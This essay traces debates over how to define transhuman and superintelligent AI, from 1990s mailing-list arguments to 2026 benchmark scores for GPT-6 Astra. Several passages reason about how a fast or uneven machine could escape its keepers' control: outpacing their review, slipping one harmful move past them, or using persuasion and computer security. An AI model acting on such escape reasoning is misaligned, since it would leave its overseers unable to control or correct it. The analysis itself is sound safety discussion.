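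Bostrom doubted that even this difference could be absolute. If a strong superintelligence is computable, he argued, then human beings could in principle simulate it "step for step", and so do everything it does. He thought it no doubt was computable and cited Church's thesis, which says roughly that any procedure a person could carry out by fixed rules is one that a simple computing machine could carry out too. The argument runs as follows:

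1. Whatever the superintelligence does when it thinks, a computer program could do.
2. A program is a long series of simple steps.
3. People with pencils, paper and enough time can carry out any series of simple steps.
4. So people could produce every answer that the superintelligence produces.

Church's thesis supports the third step better than the first, because it doesn't by itself imply that every possible mind works by computation. Most people on the list assumed this anyway.

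The old Extropian FAQ put the brain's capacity at 10¹⁷ bits per second. At that rate, six billion people each handling one bit a second, without sleep or mistakes, would need about half a year to reproduce one second of a single human-level mind. None of them would understand the thought they helped produce. They would also need the program before they could start, and the argument shows only that people could run it, not that they could have invented it.

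Still, the argument weakens the analogy with a dog. People could simulate a superintelligence, however slowly, by following written instructions. Dogs can't follow arbitrary written instructions, so no number of them could simulate a person, even with unlimited time. The gap between us and a superintelligence is therefore different from the gap between a dog and us.

The next day, Brent Allsop challenged the dog example in a different way. The molecules on the early Earth were stupider than any dog, he wrote, yet with enough of them and enough time they had produced dogs and people. If we count a dog's DNA as part of its intelligence, then dogs might eventually accomplish everything that a human mind can. But Bostrom meant speeding up one dog's brain with its design held fixed, whereas evolution alters the design. Allsop's argument therefore leads to the possibility of rewiring, which Vinge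 had mentioned in parentheses. If natural selection can produce smarter kinds of mind by blind trial, a fast mind that deliberately experiments on copies of itself might do so too, so a weak superintelligence may not stay weak.

Bostrom ended his reply to Bailey by saying that in principle we could do the same things as the superintelligences. In practice, he thought, their processing power might be so much greater, and might so quickly lead them to better methods and concepts, that "the least misleading way" to describe them would be as qualitatively superior. This is a claim about which description is most useful, and it treats a large enough difference in quantity as a difference in quality. Bailey's question about what people could do with unlimited time is then mainly of philosophical interest, since nobody dealing with a superintelligence will have unlimited time.

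### Can people understand such a mind?

Bailey had raised the question because he distrusted the word "unknowable", which Vinge had done much to popularize. In his essay, Vinge described science-fiction writers running up against "an opaque wall across the future", and in the Kelly interview he said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". By September 1998 his claim was milder: superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

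Readers often supported the stronger version by arguing that a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect, so we have no more hope of understanding posthumans than a beetle has of understanding us. In a message he had first posted in July, Finney argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people isn't informative. A fair comparison would involve something insects can do. A butterfly's instincts roughly model a world of flowers to visit and large animals to avoid. It predicts people fairly well by treating them as a threat and flying away. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people without any idea of what people are thinking. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans while most of their mental life stayed beyond our understanding.

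Finney's examples are less reassuring than he suggested. Insects avoid large animals because natural selection removed those that didn't, over an immense number of generations. People would have no such history with their first superintelligence. And although a cockroach can predict people well in some ways, it can't anticipate insecticide. Finney showed that partial prediction is possible across a very large gap in intelligence, but not that the predictable part would include whatever was most dangerous.

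Hanson objected to the idea that each level of mind is incomprehensible to the levels below it. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and they have general language, so he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain to us the concepts needed to understand a more capable mind. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept intelligent people from thinking about anything past a certain date. He had met this resistance on the list in July, when he shared a paper that used economic principles to predict the far future. Dan Clemmensen replied that the paper was well reasoned but started from unsupported assumptions about the structure and motivations of the superintelligence.

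In his reply to the commentators, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in at least a general way. He still found the mild claim, that a superhuman world would be less knowable than earlier changes, "very credible". He remained attached to the strong claim by intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a "level-headed view" like Hanson's increasingly plausible. On such a view, a superhuman might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, which drew on a huge unconscious organization and so seemed to have extraordinarily good intuition, and people could imagine such a creature fairly easily.

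In the open debate that followed, Vinge declined to specify what the world after the Singularity would be like. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, gave up and wrote "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept meant only big changes when superhumans arrive. Three days later Vinge guessed that the change would be like the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", followed by a smiley face. The two comparisons are very different for Hanson's purposes, because a chimpanzee that lives with people learns to predict a good deal of what they do, far more than a goldfish can.

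*Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue* (Bailey, 1998) tries to settle the matter by defining weak superintelligences as those whose world we can comprehend and strong ones as those whose world we can't. Bailey thought the real question was whether any knowledge is forever beyond human reach, and he saw no way to find out. He asked how we could distinguish a strong superintelligence, even if one existed, from a weak one that had "lost its marbles".

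Allen Smith proposed testing a superintelligence's ideas by following its instructions and seeing whether they achieve the goal it said they would. Bailey replied that this would fail, because knowledge completely beyond us would look like nonsense even when we tested it scientifically, and any idea in which we could detect some validity must have come from a weak superintelligence. Smith's argument is stronger. A doctor can establish that a drug cures a disease without knowing how it works, and if a machine's incomprehensible instructions kept producing cures, people would soon stop thinking it mad. But his test shows less than he claimed, because success shows that the instructions achieve the stated goal without showing what else they do.

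### Matching, predicting and checking

When list members called a mind "incomprehensible", they could mean that people can't match what it does, can't predict its actions, or can't predict the results of those actions. Bailey's opening question was about matching what such a mind does. Stross was talking about predicting its actions when he wrote that we "simply can't guess" at a strong superintelligence's motivations. Vinge's mild claim is about predicting results, since it concerns the progress such minds would bring.

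Chess shows the difference between predicting an agent's actions and predicting their results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, came up in the debate as an example of superhuman search. A beginner playing against it can't reliably predict its next move, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. But he can predict with great confidence that he will lose. It is also possible to predict an action but not its result. A visitor may watch a chemist closely enough to say which flask she will pick up next, but have no idea what will happen when she empties it into another.

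Arguments that a machine could escape human control need the first claim, but only as a claim about practice. Its keepers must be unable to match its thinking in the time they have. It makes no difference that a few billion people might reproduce its reasoning over the next several centuries. Nor does the machine have to be better in kind. A weak superintelligence that gets 2.7 years of thought out of every day is enough to put its keepers far behind, which is why Vinge could argue against confinement from speed alone. Someone who rejects strong superintelligence as mysticism has not yet answered him. (More's objection, that fast minds must still wait for slow experiments, is a more direct challenge.)

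The claim about actions matters most to people who hope to control a superintelligent machine by blocking every harmful move in advance. They may predict nearly everything it does, as Finney's butterfly does with people, and still fail because they miss one harmful move. With a fast upload, the only problem might be that they understand its reasons too late, since those reasons could be understandable to anyone who had a few years to study them.

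Total ignorance about the results of superintelligence would undermine the arguments for safety work too, because they depend on predicting that a machine with the wrong goals would do great harm and that one with better goals would do less. Stross thought a god of perfect benevolence and a killing machine about equally unlikely. Someone who knew nothing more would have reason to be nervous but no reason to prefer one design over another. Clemmensen was right that such predictions depend on assumptions about motives, but the builders of an AI have some influence over its motives. Vinge relied on this when he wrote in 1993 that people have the freedom to "establish initial conditions", even if it wasn't clear which ones to choose.

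A narrower version of the claim about results does support caution. People may know roughly what a machine is trying to achieve and still be unable to foresee the side effects of a particular plan. Smith's test could then come back positive and the harm appear later. This matters less if people can try the plan on a small scale first. Vinge expected a very fast transition, which would leave little time for trials. But he told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation was "a matter of life and death".

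## How far above a person did each definition set the line?

Calling a mind faster than people, or better in kind, doesn't specify how far ahead it must be to count as transhuman or superintelligent. Between 1997 and 2001, list members tried four ways of setting that distance. Bostrom compared the machine with the best people in each field, and Billy Brown added up its abilities. Yudkowsky compared its lead over people to familiar gaps between minds. He also passed on a suggestion to use computing power alone, from someone whose name he had forgotten.

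### Better than the best people at almost everything

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he names are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He wrote the paper in 1997 to forecast when such a machine would arrive, so he wanted a definition that didn't depend on how it was built. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

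The standard is harder to meet than it looks, because the best human brain is a different one in each field. A machine that equalled the best physicist at physics, the best diplomat at diplomacy and so on would outclass every person who has ever lived. It would still not be a superintelligence, because Bostrom requires it to be "much smarter" than the best people, though he does not say by how much. "Practically every" also allows exceptions, without limiting their number or importance. A machine could therefore qualify if it excelled at everything except judging what people want, even though that ability might matter most to its makers.

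Bostrom used the definition to rule out companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This answers Sullivan, who argued in the 1998 debate that companies were already superintelligences. A company can converse through a spokesman, but the spokesman talks only as well as a person does. The company is therefore not much better at conversation than the best human talker, and it fails the test even if we call it an intellect.

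In his FAQ entry of August 1998, Bostrom wrote "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter than", but both wordings set a single threshold. Neither includes a term for a machine that is somewhat better than the best people in every field, or for one that is vastly better in half of all fields and very poor in the rest.

### The area under a curve

In *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, the first instalment of a planned paper on intelligence enhancement, Brown (1999) set aside whether a machine is "really" intelligent and asked what problems it can solve, and how well. His approach allowed for minds with uneven abilities. He observed that people have many separate abilities and that we forgive large weaknesses in some of them, as when we don't call a brilliant engineer stupid for being bad at parties.

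He explained this with a graph. Put the different cognitive abilities along the horizontal axis and the level of each on the vertical axis. What people commonly call intelligence is then the area under the curve, distorted by their ideas about which abilities are important. Brown gave no formula, but his picture amounts to a weighted sum:

T = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here each *a* is the mind's level in one field, each *w* is the importance we attach to that field, and T is the total. A mind is human-equivalent if its total falls within the human range, transhuman if its total is "well beyond the human range", and a superintelligence if its total is "astronomically large". Brown added that even a superintelligence could still lack normal human ability in some fields.

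With ordinary weights, anything that meets Bostrom's definition has a total above the human range, so Brown would call it at least transhuman. He might not call it superintelligent, because a mind can be much smarter than the best people without being astronomically smarter. Conversely, a machine with an enormous total might fail Bostrom's definition because it can't hold a conversation, which is a reason Bostrom gave for not counting the scientific community as a superintelligence.

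Hal Finney replied that Brown had made a great start, but he could not see how to mark the vertical axis above the human range. Nobody can score more than 100 percent on an ordinary test. Even on an open-ended one, he asked, how much better would you have to do to have an IQ of 400 rather than 350? Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, so a score mainly reflects how rare a performance is. On a normal curve, 190 already marks about one person in a billion. A score of 400 would be too rare to occur in any human population, and it would not measure how much more its owner could do.

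Finney also worried about cheating. Someone who takes a memory test with pencil and paper can "remember" a list of almost any length, and the standard formulas would raise his IQ accordingly. Finney granted that such aids make a person effectively more intelligent, and thought this was one reason culture had advanced since the cavemen. But someone who writes down hundreds of digits and reads them back is still an ordinary person. Similarly, if the total score includes digit memory with no upper limit, a machine's storage alone would raise its score.

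The next day Brown proposed testing each ability separately with its own open-ended test, weighting the results by subjective importance, and combining them. Then he conceded that the result "really isn't meaningful" for a mind whose abilities aren't distributed roughly like a human's. He wrote that an enhanced human and an AI might both score 500, but the AI would probably be far better at some things and far worse at others. This concession is damaging because AI was the case the scale was needed for. He also agreed that memorizing digits had little to do with intelligence.

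He still put measurable human IQs at up to about 200 or 250 and transhuman IQs at the high 200s to a few thousand, though the tests would become less meaningful at higher scores. He measured superintelligence by raw processing power instead of IQ. A superintelligence would have at least thousands of times the processing power of a human brain, and soon millions or billions of times.

Within a day, Brown was measuring transhumans by IQ and superintelligences by processing power, with no rule for converting between the two. Under these definitions, an AI with an IQ of 1,000 and ten thousand times a brain's processing power would be both transhuman and superintelligent, while one with an IQ of 20,000 running on the equivalent of a single brain would be neither.

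### Einstein, a chimpanzee and possibly a rock

Two years later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used comparisons rather than units. Its glossary defines "transhuman" as a level of ability "substantially in advance" of what humans have. Weak transhumanity is a lead comparable to Einstein's over the average person, and strong transhumanity is a lead comparable to a human's over a chimpanzee.

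These comparisons avoid Finney's objection because they don't need a test that works above the human range, and most readers have some feeling for both gaps. But the comparisons do need a starting point, which the glossary doesn't give. If the gap is measured from an average person, then Einstein himself was weakly transhuman, which can't be right for a level that is supposed to be above the human one. Presumably the machine must be as far above the best people as Einstein was above the average person. That threshold is much higher, and a reader who takes the definition literally could easily miss it.

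It is also unclear which fields the Einstein comparison covers. Einstein's great lead was in physics, and nobody claims that he was equally far ahead at learning languages or managing an office. A machine with that lead only in physics would be very different from one with the same lead in every field.

"Superintelligence" has its own entry, which defines it as a level of ability "enormously in advance" of the human one. Yudkowsky keeps the usual division between a weak kind, which is only faster, and a strong kind, which he compares to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, a dog, or possibly a rock. Because both entries use the chimpanzee comparison, a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees is both strongly transhuman and strongly superintelligent, although the transhuman entry requires a substantial lead and the superintelligence entry an enormous one. The dog and the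 rock don't make the threshold much clearer, because they differ so widely in ability that a lead "similar" to one or the other could be almost any size.

The four terms also don't form a single scale. Despite its name, weak superintelligence doesn't rank above strong transhumanity, because a sped-up human mind is not qualitatively smarter than anyone. The glossary also has no term for minds in the wide range between Einstein's lead over ordinary people and a human's lead over a chimpanzee.

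Yudkowsky didn't treat any of this as final, and still called the definition an open issue during the argument over contact lenses. When someone on the list asked for transhumanist definitions in December 2001, Yudkowsky sent nine, including "seed AI", "hard takeoff" and "computronium" (matter turned into the most efficient computer physics allows), but not "transhuman" or "superintelligence".

### Counting operations

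The entry for superintelligence also contains the most exact proposal of the period, though Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that he can't remember who made it. A "transhuman" mind would have perhaps three or four times the computing capacity of a human, and a "superintelligence" would have a hundred or a thousand times that of a human. A "Power" would have billions or trillions of times the computing power of everybody on Earth put together.

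Defining a Power with a number was somewhat new. *Word Page*, a glossary Anders Sandberg kept on Transhuman Page, defines a Power only as a posthuman entity of "tremendous intelligence and capability", and credits the term to Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

To use the scale one needs a figure for the brain. Yudkowsky takes about 10¹⁴ synapses working at about 200 signals a second. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which he rounds up to 10¹⁷ and treats as an upper bound. With 10¹⁷ for one person and about six billion people alive in 2001, the bands are these:

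| Band | Times one human brain | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Transhuman | 3 to 4 | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Superintelligence | 100 to 1,000 | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Power | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10³⁵ to 6 × 10³⁸ |

The suggestion leaves most of the scale unnamed. It has no term for a mind with twice a human's capacity, or for one with twenty times. It also has no term for minds between the top of the superintelligence band and the bottom of the Power band, a range over which capacity grows by a factor of six million billion.

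Yudkowsky's own example falls into this gap. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler had worked out the performance of a mechanical computer built from diamond-like rods, each a few thousand atoms in size, which slide past one another to do logic. This "rod logic" was deliberately crude. Drexler wanted a design simple enough to analyse, as a lower limit on what molecular manufacturing could do. By the glossary's figures a one-kilogram rod logic holds 10¹² processors, each carrying out 10⁹ instructions a second, and draws about 100 kilowatts:

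- 10¹² × 10⁹ = 10²¹ operations a second for the nanocomputer
- 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁴, so it has ten thousand times the capacity of a brain

That is ten times the upper figure for a superintelligence but far below the figure for a Power. Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that a desktop rod logic "suffices for superintelligence under this definition", so he must have read the bands as minimums. On that reading, a mind with twenty times human capacity is transhuman and one with ten thousand times is superintelligent, which leaves no gaps between the bands.

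(The inputs are a little untidy. In the December message Yudkowsky multiplied the same two numbers and got ten thousand billion billion, which is ten times too many. The glossary also fits its kilogram into one cubic centimetre, which would make it nearly 300 times as dense as diamond. Neither slip affects the classification, since the machine clears the threshold of 100 with a great deal to spare.)

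A more serious difficulty is that the hardware has the ten-thousandfold lead whatever program it runs. The suggestion requires a "mind" with that much capacity, which at least rules out a program that only searches for prime numbers. But suppose the nanocomputer runs the upload of one ordinary person at her ordinary speed and leaves the other 99.99 percent of its capacity idle. She would meet the requirement while being no more capable than she was before. To exclude her, we would have to count only the capacity that the mind uses.

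Even that isn't enough, because programs can waste capacity. Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Simulating every neuron individually would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The other estimate, 10¹⁴, comes from Moravec, who took the computing power a robot needs to detect edges in an image, a job the retina also does, and scaled it up from the retina to the whole brain. Bostrom thought programmers might eventually approach the lower figure by replacing each block of a thousand neurons with a shortcut that gives the same results.

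If both programs run the same person at the same speed, they produce the same thoughts, even though one uses a thousand times as much computing as the other. If we take 10¹⁴ as the human standard, the less efficient version counts as a superintelligence. Making its code more efficient could bring it back to human level without changing any of the person's thoughts.

The choice between the two estimates also shifts every threshold on the scale. A machine that performs 10¹⁷ operations a second has the capacity of one person by the higher estimate and of a thousand people by the lower, so it is human-level by one and superintelligent by the other. A thousandfold error is too large for the definition, because its lowest two thresholds are closer together than that. The error mattered less to Bostrom, who was using capacity to predict when human-level hardware would arrive. Computers were improving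 so quickly that it moved the date by only ten or fifteen years.

Yudkowsky's sentence mentions "computing capacity (or cognitive capacity)". If cognitive capacity means what the mind can actually do, wasted operations no longer count. But then somebody has to measure what the mind can do, which raises the same problem of an unmarked axis as with Brown and Finney.

The numbers are useful at the top of the scale, where they distinguish a superintelligence that fits on a desk from a Power that would need something closer to an industry. Reaching even the lowest figure for a Power would take 6 × 10¹⁴ of the rod-logic machines, which together would weigh 600 billion tonnes and use about 350 times as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. The more speculative electronic designs that Yudkowsky mentions, at 10²⁵ operations a second, would cut the number of machines by a factor of ten thousand.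 Unfortunately, most people on the lists argued about superintelligences and Powers under one heading.

### Three minds under four definitions

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see with three hypothetical minds. The first is an average person, uploaded and running at a thousand times normal speed. The second is ahead of the best humans in every field by as much as Einstein was ahead of the average person in physics. The third is far better than people at a few things and worse than the average person at the rest.

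Some invented numbers can illustrate how the uneven mind compares with the Einstein-like one. Suppose there are ten fields and the average person scores 10 in each, for a total of 100. The uneven mind scores 200 in three fields and 5 in the other seven, for a total of 635. If the best people score 20 in their own fields, an Einstein-sized margin is 10 points. The Einstein-like mind then scores 30 in every field, for a total of 300.

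| Definition | Average upload at 1,000 times speed | Einstein-sized lead over the best humans in every field | Uneven mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent, if the lead counts as "much" | Not superintelligent |
| Total ability | Human-equivalent on untimed tests, at least transhuman on timed ones | Transhuman | Transhuman |
| Comparison | Weakly superintelligent | Weakly transhuman | Near-human |
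| Computing capacity | Superintelligent | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware |

The definitions differ most on the fast upload. By the wording of Bostrom's paper, she is not a superintelligence, because an average person with more time is not much smarter than the best mathematician. Yet Bostrom's FAQ entry counts an accelerated human mind as "weak superintelligence". Judging her by a day's output doesn't fully remove the conflict, since in some fields an average person probably would not beat the best specialists even with years to prepare.

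She scores 100 on Brown's total if the tests are untimed. If the score counts work done per hour, she gets 10,000 in each field and 100,000 altogether. It is unclear whether a thousand times the human average is "astronomically large". She narrowly misses the hardware criterion in Brown's second message, because she has one thousand times a brain's processing power and he asks for "thousands". In Yudkowsky's glossary she is weakly superintelligent but not even weakly transhuman, unless speed alone can amount to an Einstein-sized lead. Only the capacity scale gives her a clear classification. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a tenth of what the one-kilogram nanocomputer could perform, she is a superintelligence.

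People who worry about smarter-than-human machines are usually thinking of something like the Einstein-like mind. The definitions based on ability all place it above us but give it different names. It falls in Bostrom's top category, Brown's middle one, and Yudkowsky's lowest one above the human level. A forecast that "superintelligence" will arrive by some date could therefore come true by Bostrom's definition decades before it came true by the others. We can't place this mind on the capacity scale until we know what hardware it runs on. Einstein's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, so a large lead in ability evidently doesn't require a large lead in hardware, and the machine might have no more capacity than a person.

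The choice of fields matters a great deal for the uneven mind. Yudkowsky's entry for "near-human AI", an AI with "some transhuman and some infrahuman abilities", seems to fit it. He describes such an AI as able to deal with humans as a game-theoretic equal, meaning that neither side can simply overpower the other. For the same set of scores, this description is reasonable if the mind's three strong fields are chess, arithmetic and recognizing birdsong, but much less reasonable if they are persuasion, computer security and planning.

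Brown's total hides that difference, and it also depends on how the fields are weighted and divided. The result is fairly robust to changes in the weights, since the uneven mind's total falls to the human average only if its three strong fields together carry less than about 2.6 percent of the weight. Splitting fields can have the same effect less noticeably. If somebody divides "social skills" into bargaining, teaching, consoling and so on until there are 117 fields, and the mind is still strong in only three, it and the average person both score 1,170. Brown thought that the number of fields might be infinite.

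Finney's question about the vertical axis raises an even more serious problem. Suppose that each tenfold improvement in a field counts as one step, as on the scale for earthquakes, so that a level of 10 becomes 1 and a level of 100 becomes 2. The average person's total is then 10. The uneven mind gets 11.8, which might well be inside the human range, and the Einstein-like mind gets 14.8. The uneven mind had more than twice the Einstein-like mind's total on the original axis, but it has the lower total on this one. Brown doesn't say in the messages which axis to use.

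## Where does a human-level mind begin?

Each of the four definitions sets its threshold somewhere above human level, so each depends on where human level is. List members rarely noticed that they disagreed about this. In the September 1998 debate, Max More wrote that he had "no doubt" people would eventually build human-level AI. He doubted only that drastically superintelligent machines would follow immediately. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, but he used "human-equivalent" in his reply for two machines with very different abilities.

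### Every human ability, plus a computer's advantages

In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky first took More to mean a machine with every human ability. He argued that such a machine would be "considerably on the other side of transhuman" rather than human-equivalent. As a computer, it would also have what he called "The AI Advantage". It could carry out long, exact procedures very quickly and without mistakes, because its memory would be perfect and nothing would distract it.

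He expected these advantages to reinforce the human abilities. In *Singularity Analysis*, he imagines combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and would automatically examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. If the two were more closely integrated, the dozen positions that Kasparov consciously considers could be the dozen most plausible futures five moves ahead.

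Yudkowsky's other example is programming. People see shapes without reasoning about them because the brain has a visual cortex. Human programmers have no equivalent for code, so they are like someone trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive code as directly as people see shapes.

The argument depends on the machine being able to use its fast, exact procedures as part of its own thinking. Emmanuel Charpentier, another list member, doubted this. He expected the first AI to be a network of associations like the brain and to share the brain's faults, including a tendency to make mistakes, so he wanted precision removed from the list of advantages. On 10 September, Yudkowsky replied that Deep Blue is stupid, but "it is stupid far faster than any human", and that he was claiming precision only for low-level tasks with a complete set of instructions.

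This reply doesn't fully answer Charpentier. A network that runs on perfectly reliable chips can still reason unreliably, just as a steady heartbeat doesn't make a person better at long division. To benefit from the chips' precision, the mind needs some way to delegate work to them.

### A total equal to a person's

Later in the same message, Yudkowsky used "human-equivalent" for a machine with only "partial human consciousness" that matches a person's overall ability with the help of the AI Advantage. Such a machine would lack some human abilities, or have weak versions of them, and make up the difference with speed and precision. He thought an AI running on a tenth of a brain's computing power might stay at the human level for years.

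Invented numbers can illustrate the gap between the two machines. Suppose a person has 100 points of human ability and no machine advantages. An AI with all 100 points and another 60 from its advantages has 160. An AI with 40 points of human ability and 60 from its advantages has 100, as does one with 70 points of human ability and 30 from its advantages. (Adding the points is a simplification, since Yudkowsky expected human abilities and machine advantages to reinforce each other.) If human level means a total of 100, very different minds can reach it, as with Brown's area under the curve.

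Yudkowsky's disagreement with More depends partly on what "human-level AI" means. If it means an AI with every human ability, that AI is well above people when it arrives, and More has granted much of what he meant to doubt. If it means an AI that only matches a person's overall ability, that AI may have no lead over its makers, and More's doubt is reasonable. The two could have agreed about how AI would develop and still have argued about whether human-level AI implies superhuman AI.

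Computing power offered another way to set a single human level. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec extrapolates from the retina to estimate the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He cites in support the chess machine Deep Blue, which ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate, and played about as well as Kasparov. This is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible.

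But the comparison doesn't measure that efficiency separately. If it were one in three thousand, the same match would imply a brain about a hundred times as powerful. A pocket calculator beats almost everybody at arithmetic with far less computing power than Deep Blue, so a comparison based on arithmetic would have to assume a very different efficiency. Skill in one field therefore can't show how much computing the whole mind does.

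Yudkowsky rejected the chess comparison for another reason. In September 1999 he wrote that Deep Blue's feat "cannot be compared to cognition". In another message he explained that people have features Deep Blue lacks, but don't have its "built-in billion-move chess-extrapolation trees".

A single level leaves out most of what someone planning safety precautions needs to know, such as whether the machine could break into its laboratory's computers, talk a guard into helping it, or pursue a plan for several weeks. A machine with a total of 100 might be able to do all, some or none of these things. The total also doesn't show how much the machine would gain from one improvement. If programmers supplied all the human abilities missing from the AI that scored 40 for human abilities and 60 for machine advantages, its total would rise from 100 to 160. The person who also scored 100 couldn't improve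 this way, because they already have those abilities.

### Hall's diahuman AI

In *Beyond AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, proposed a vocabulary for this problem using Greek prefixes. He thought "human-equivalent" was misleading because programs had already passed the human range in some fields, such as chess, but had not yet reached it in others, such as reading and writing.

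| Hall's term | Meaning of the prefix | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Below | AI that is less able than people and subordinate to them |
| Diahuman | Across | AI in the course of crossing the human range |
| Epihuman | Upon, just above | AI somewhat more able than any individual person |
| Hyperhuman | Far above | AI vastly more able than any individual person |
| Parahuman | Alongside | AI designed to work closely with people |
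| Allohuman | Other | AI whose mental make-up differs from ours |

The first four terms name levels, while "parahuman" and "allohuman" describe an AI's relation or resemblance to people. The Latin prefix *trans-* also means "across", so "transhuman" would have been the obvious word for AI crossing the human range. Hall rejected it because it already referred to enhanced people.

Hall used "diahuman" mainly for a period in the development of AI, and only secondarily for a particular machine in that period. He thought the period was just beginning in 2007, and he expected its central achievement to be machines that could learn for themselves. Because the term describes a period, it still applies if AI crosses the human range in one field decades before another, and nobody has to name the year in which AI became human-level.

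"Diahuman" is a poor warning sign for the same reason. It covers both a system that plays superb chess but can barely read and one that surpasses people in every important field but one. If machines reach the human level in different fields at different times, no machine may ever be simply equal to a person. By the time its last ability reaches that level, the others may be far above it. Hall's account therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky's first argument, although it doesn't depend on computers having built-in speed and precision.

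### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began offering to customers in September 2026, has uneven abilities of this kind. It scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems meant to challenge specialists. Very few people could even attempt these problems.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less well on a set of games that ordinary people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the games as unfamiliar turn-based environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan a sequence of actions. The games require no language or outside knowledge, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness.

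It also scores 99.9 percent on another harness. A harness is the software that presents each game to the model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

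Most of the gap seems to come from access to earlier work, not from reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scores 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort is set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for retaining reasoning and condensing conversations in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both features enabled.

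Each harness has some merit for comparing models with people. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and the adapter gives the model something similar. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should manage with the simpler interface, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. It earlier objected to special harnesses because people could build the answers into them. The Decoder reports that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 percent on a familiar environment with a handmade harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. That objection applies less to the adapter, which preserves Astra's own work and doesn't supply a strategy.

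The humans' 100 percent means that people can solve every environment, not that each of the roughly 500 members of the public who took part solved them all. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who finished it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. It still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the real world isn't.

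AI crossed this part of the human range quickly. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Sol later scored 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, and the comparable score for Astra is 62.7 percent, not 99.9 percent. Anyone who relied on this weakness for protection in the spring would have lost most of that protection by September.

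ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of Kasparov calling on Deep Blue, except that Astra built the fast search programs itself. ARC Prize warns that its human participants had no such tools, so the result measures the model and its tools together. Finney had made a similar point about people who take memory tests with pencil and paper.

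People can reasonably argue about which harness is fair for comparing minds, but a safety assessment should measure what a machine can do with the best software somebody is likely to give it.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. An AI can score up to 10 points on each of ten broad abilities, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

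| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests are often simple. To test storage, an examiner might ask the AI to recall an address she mentioned earlier in the day. To test reasoning, she might ask it to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, telling it only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 got no points for either kind of task.

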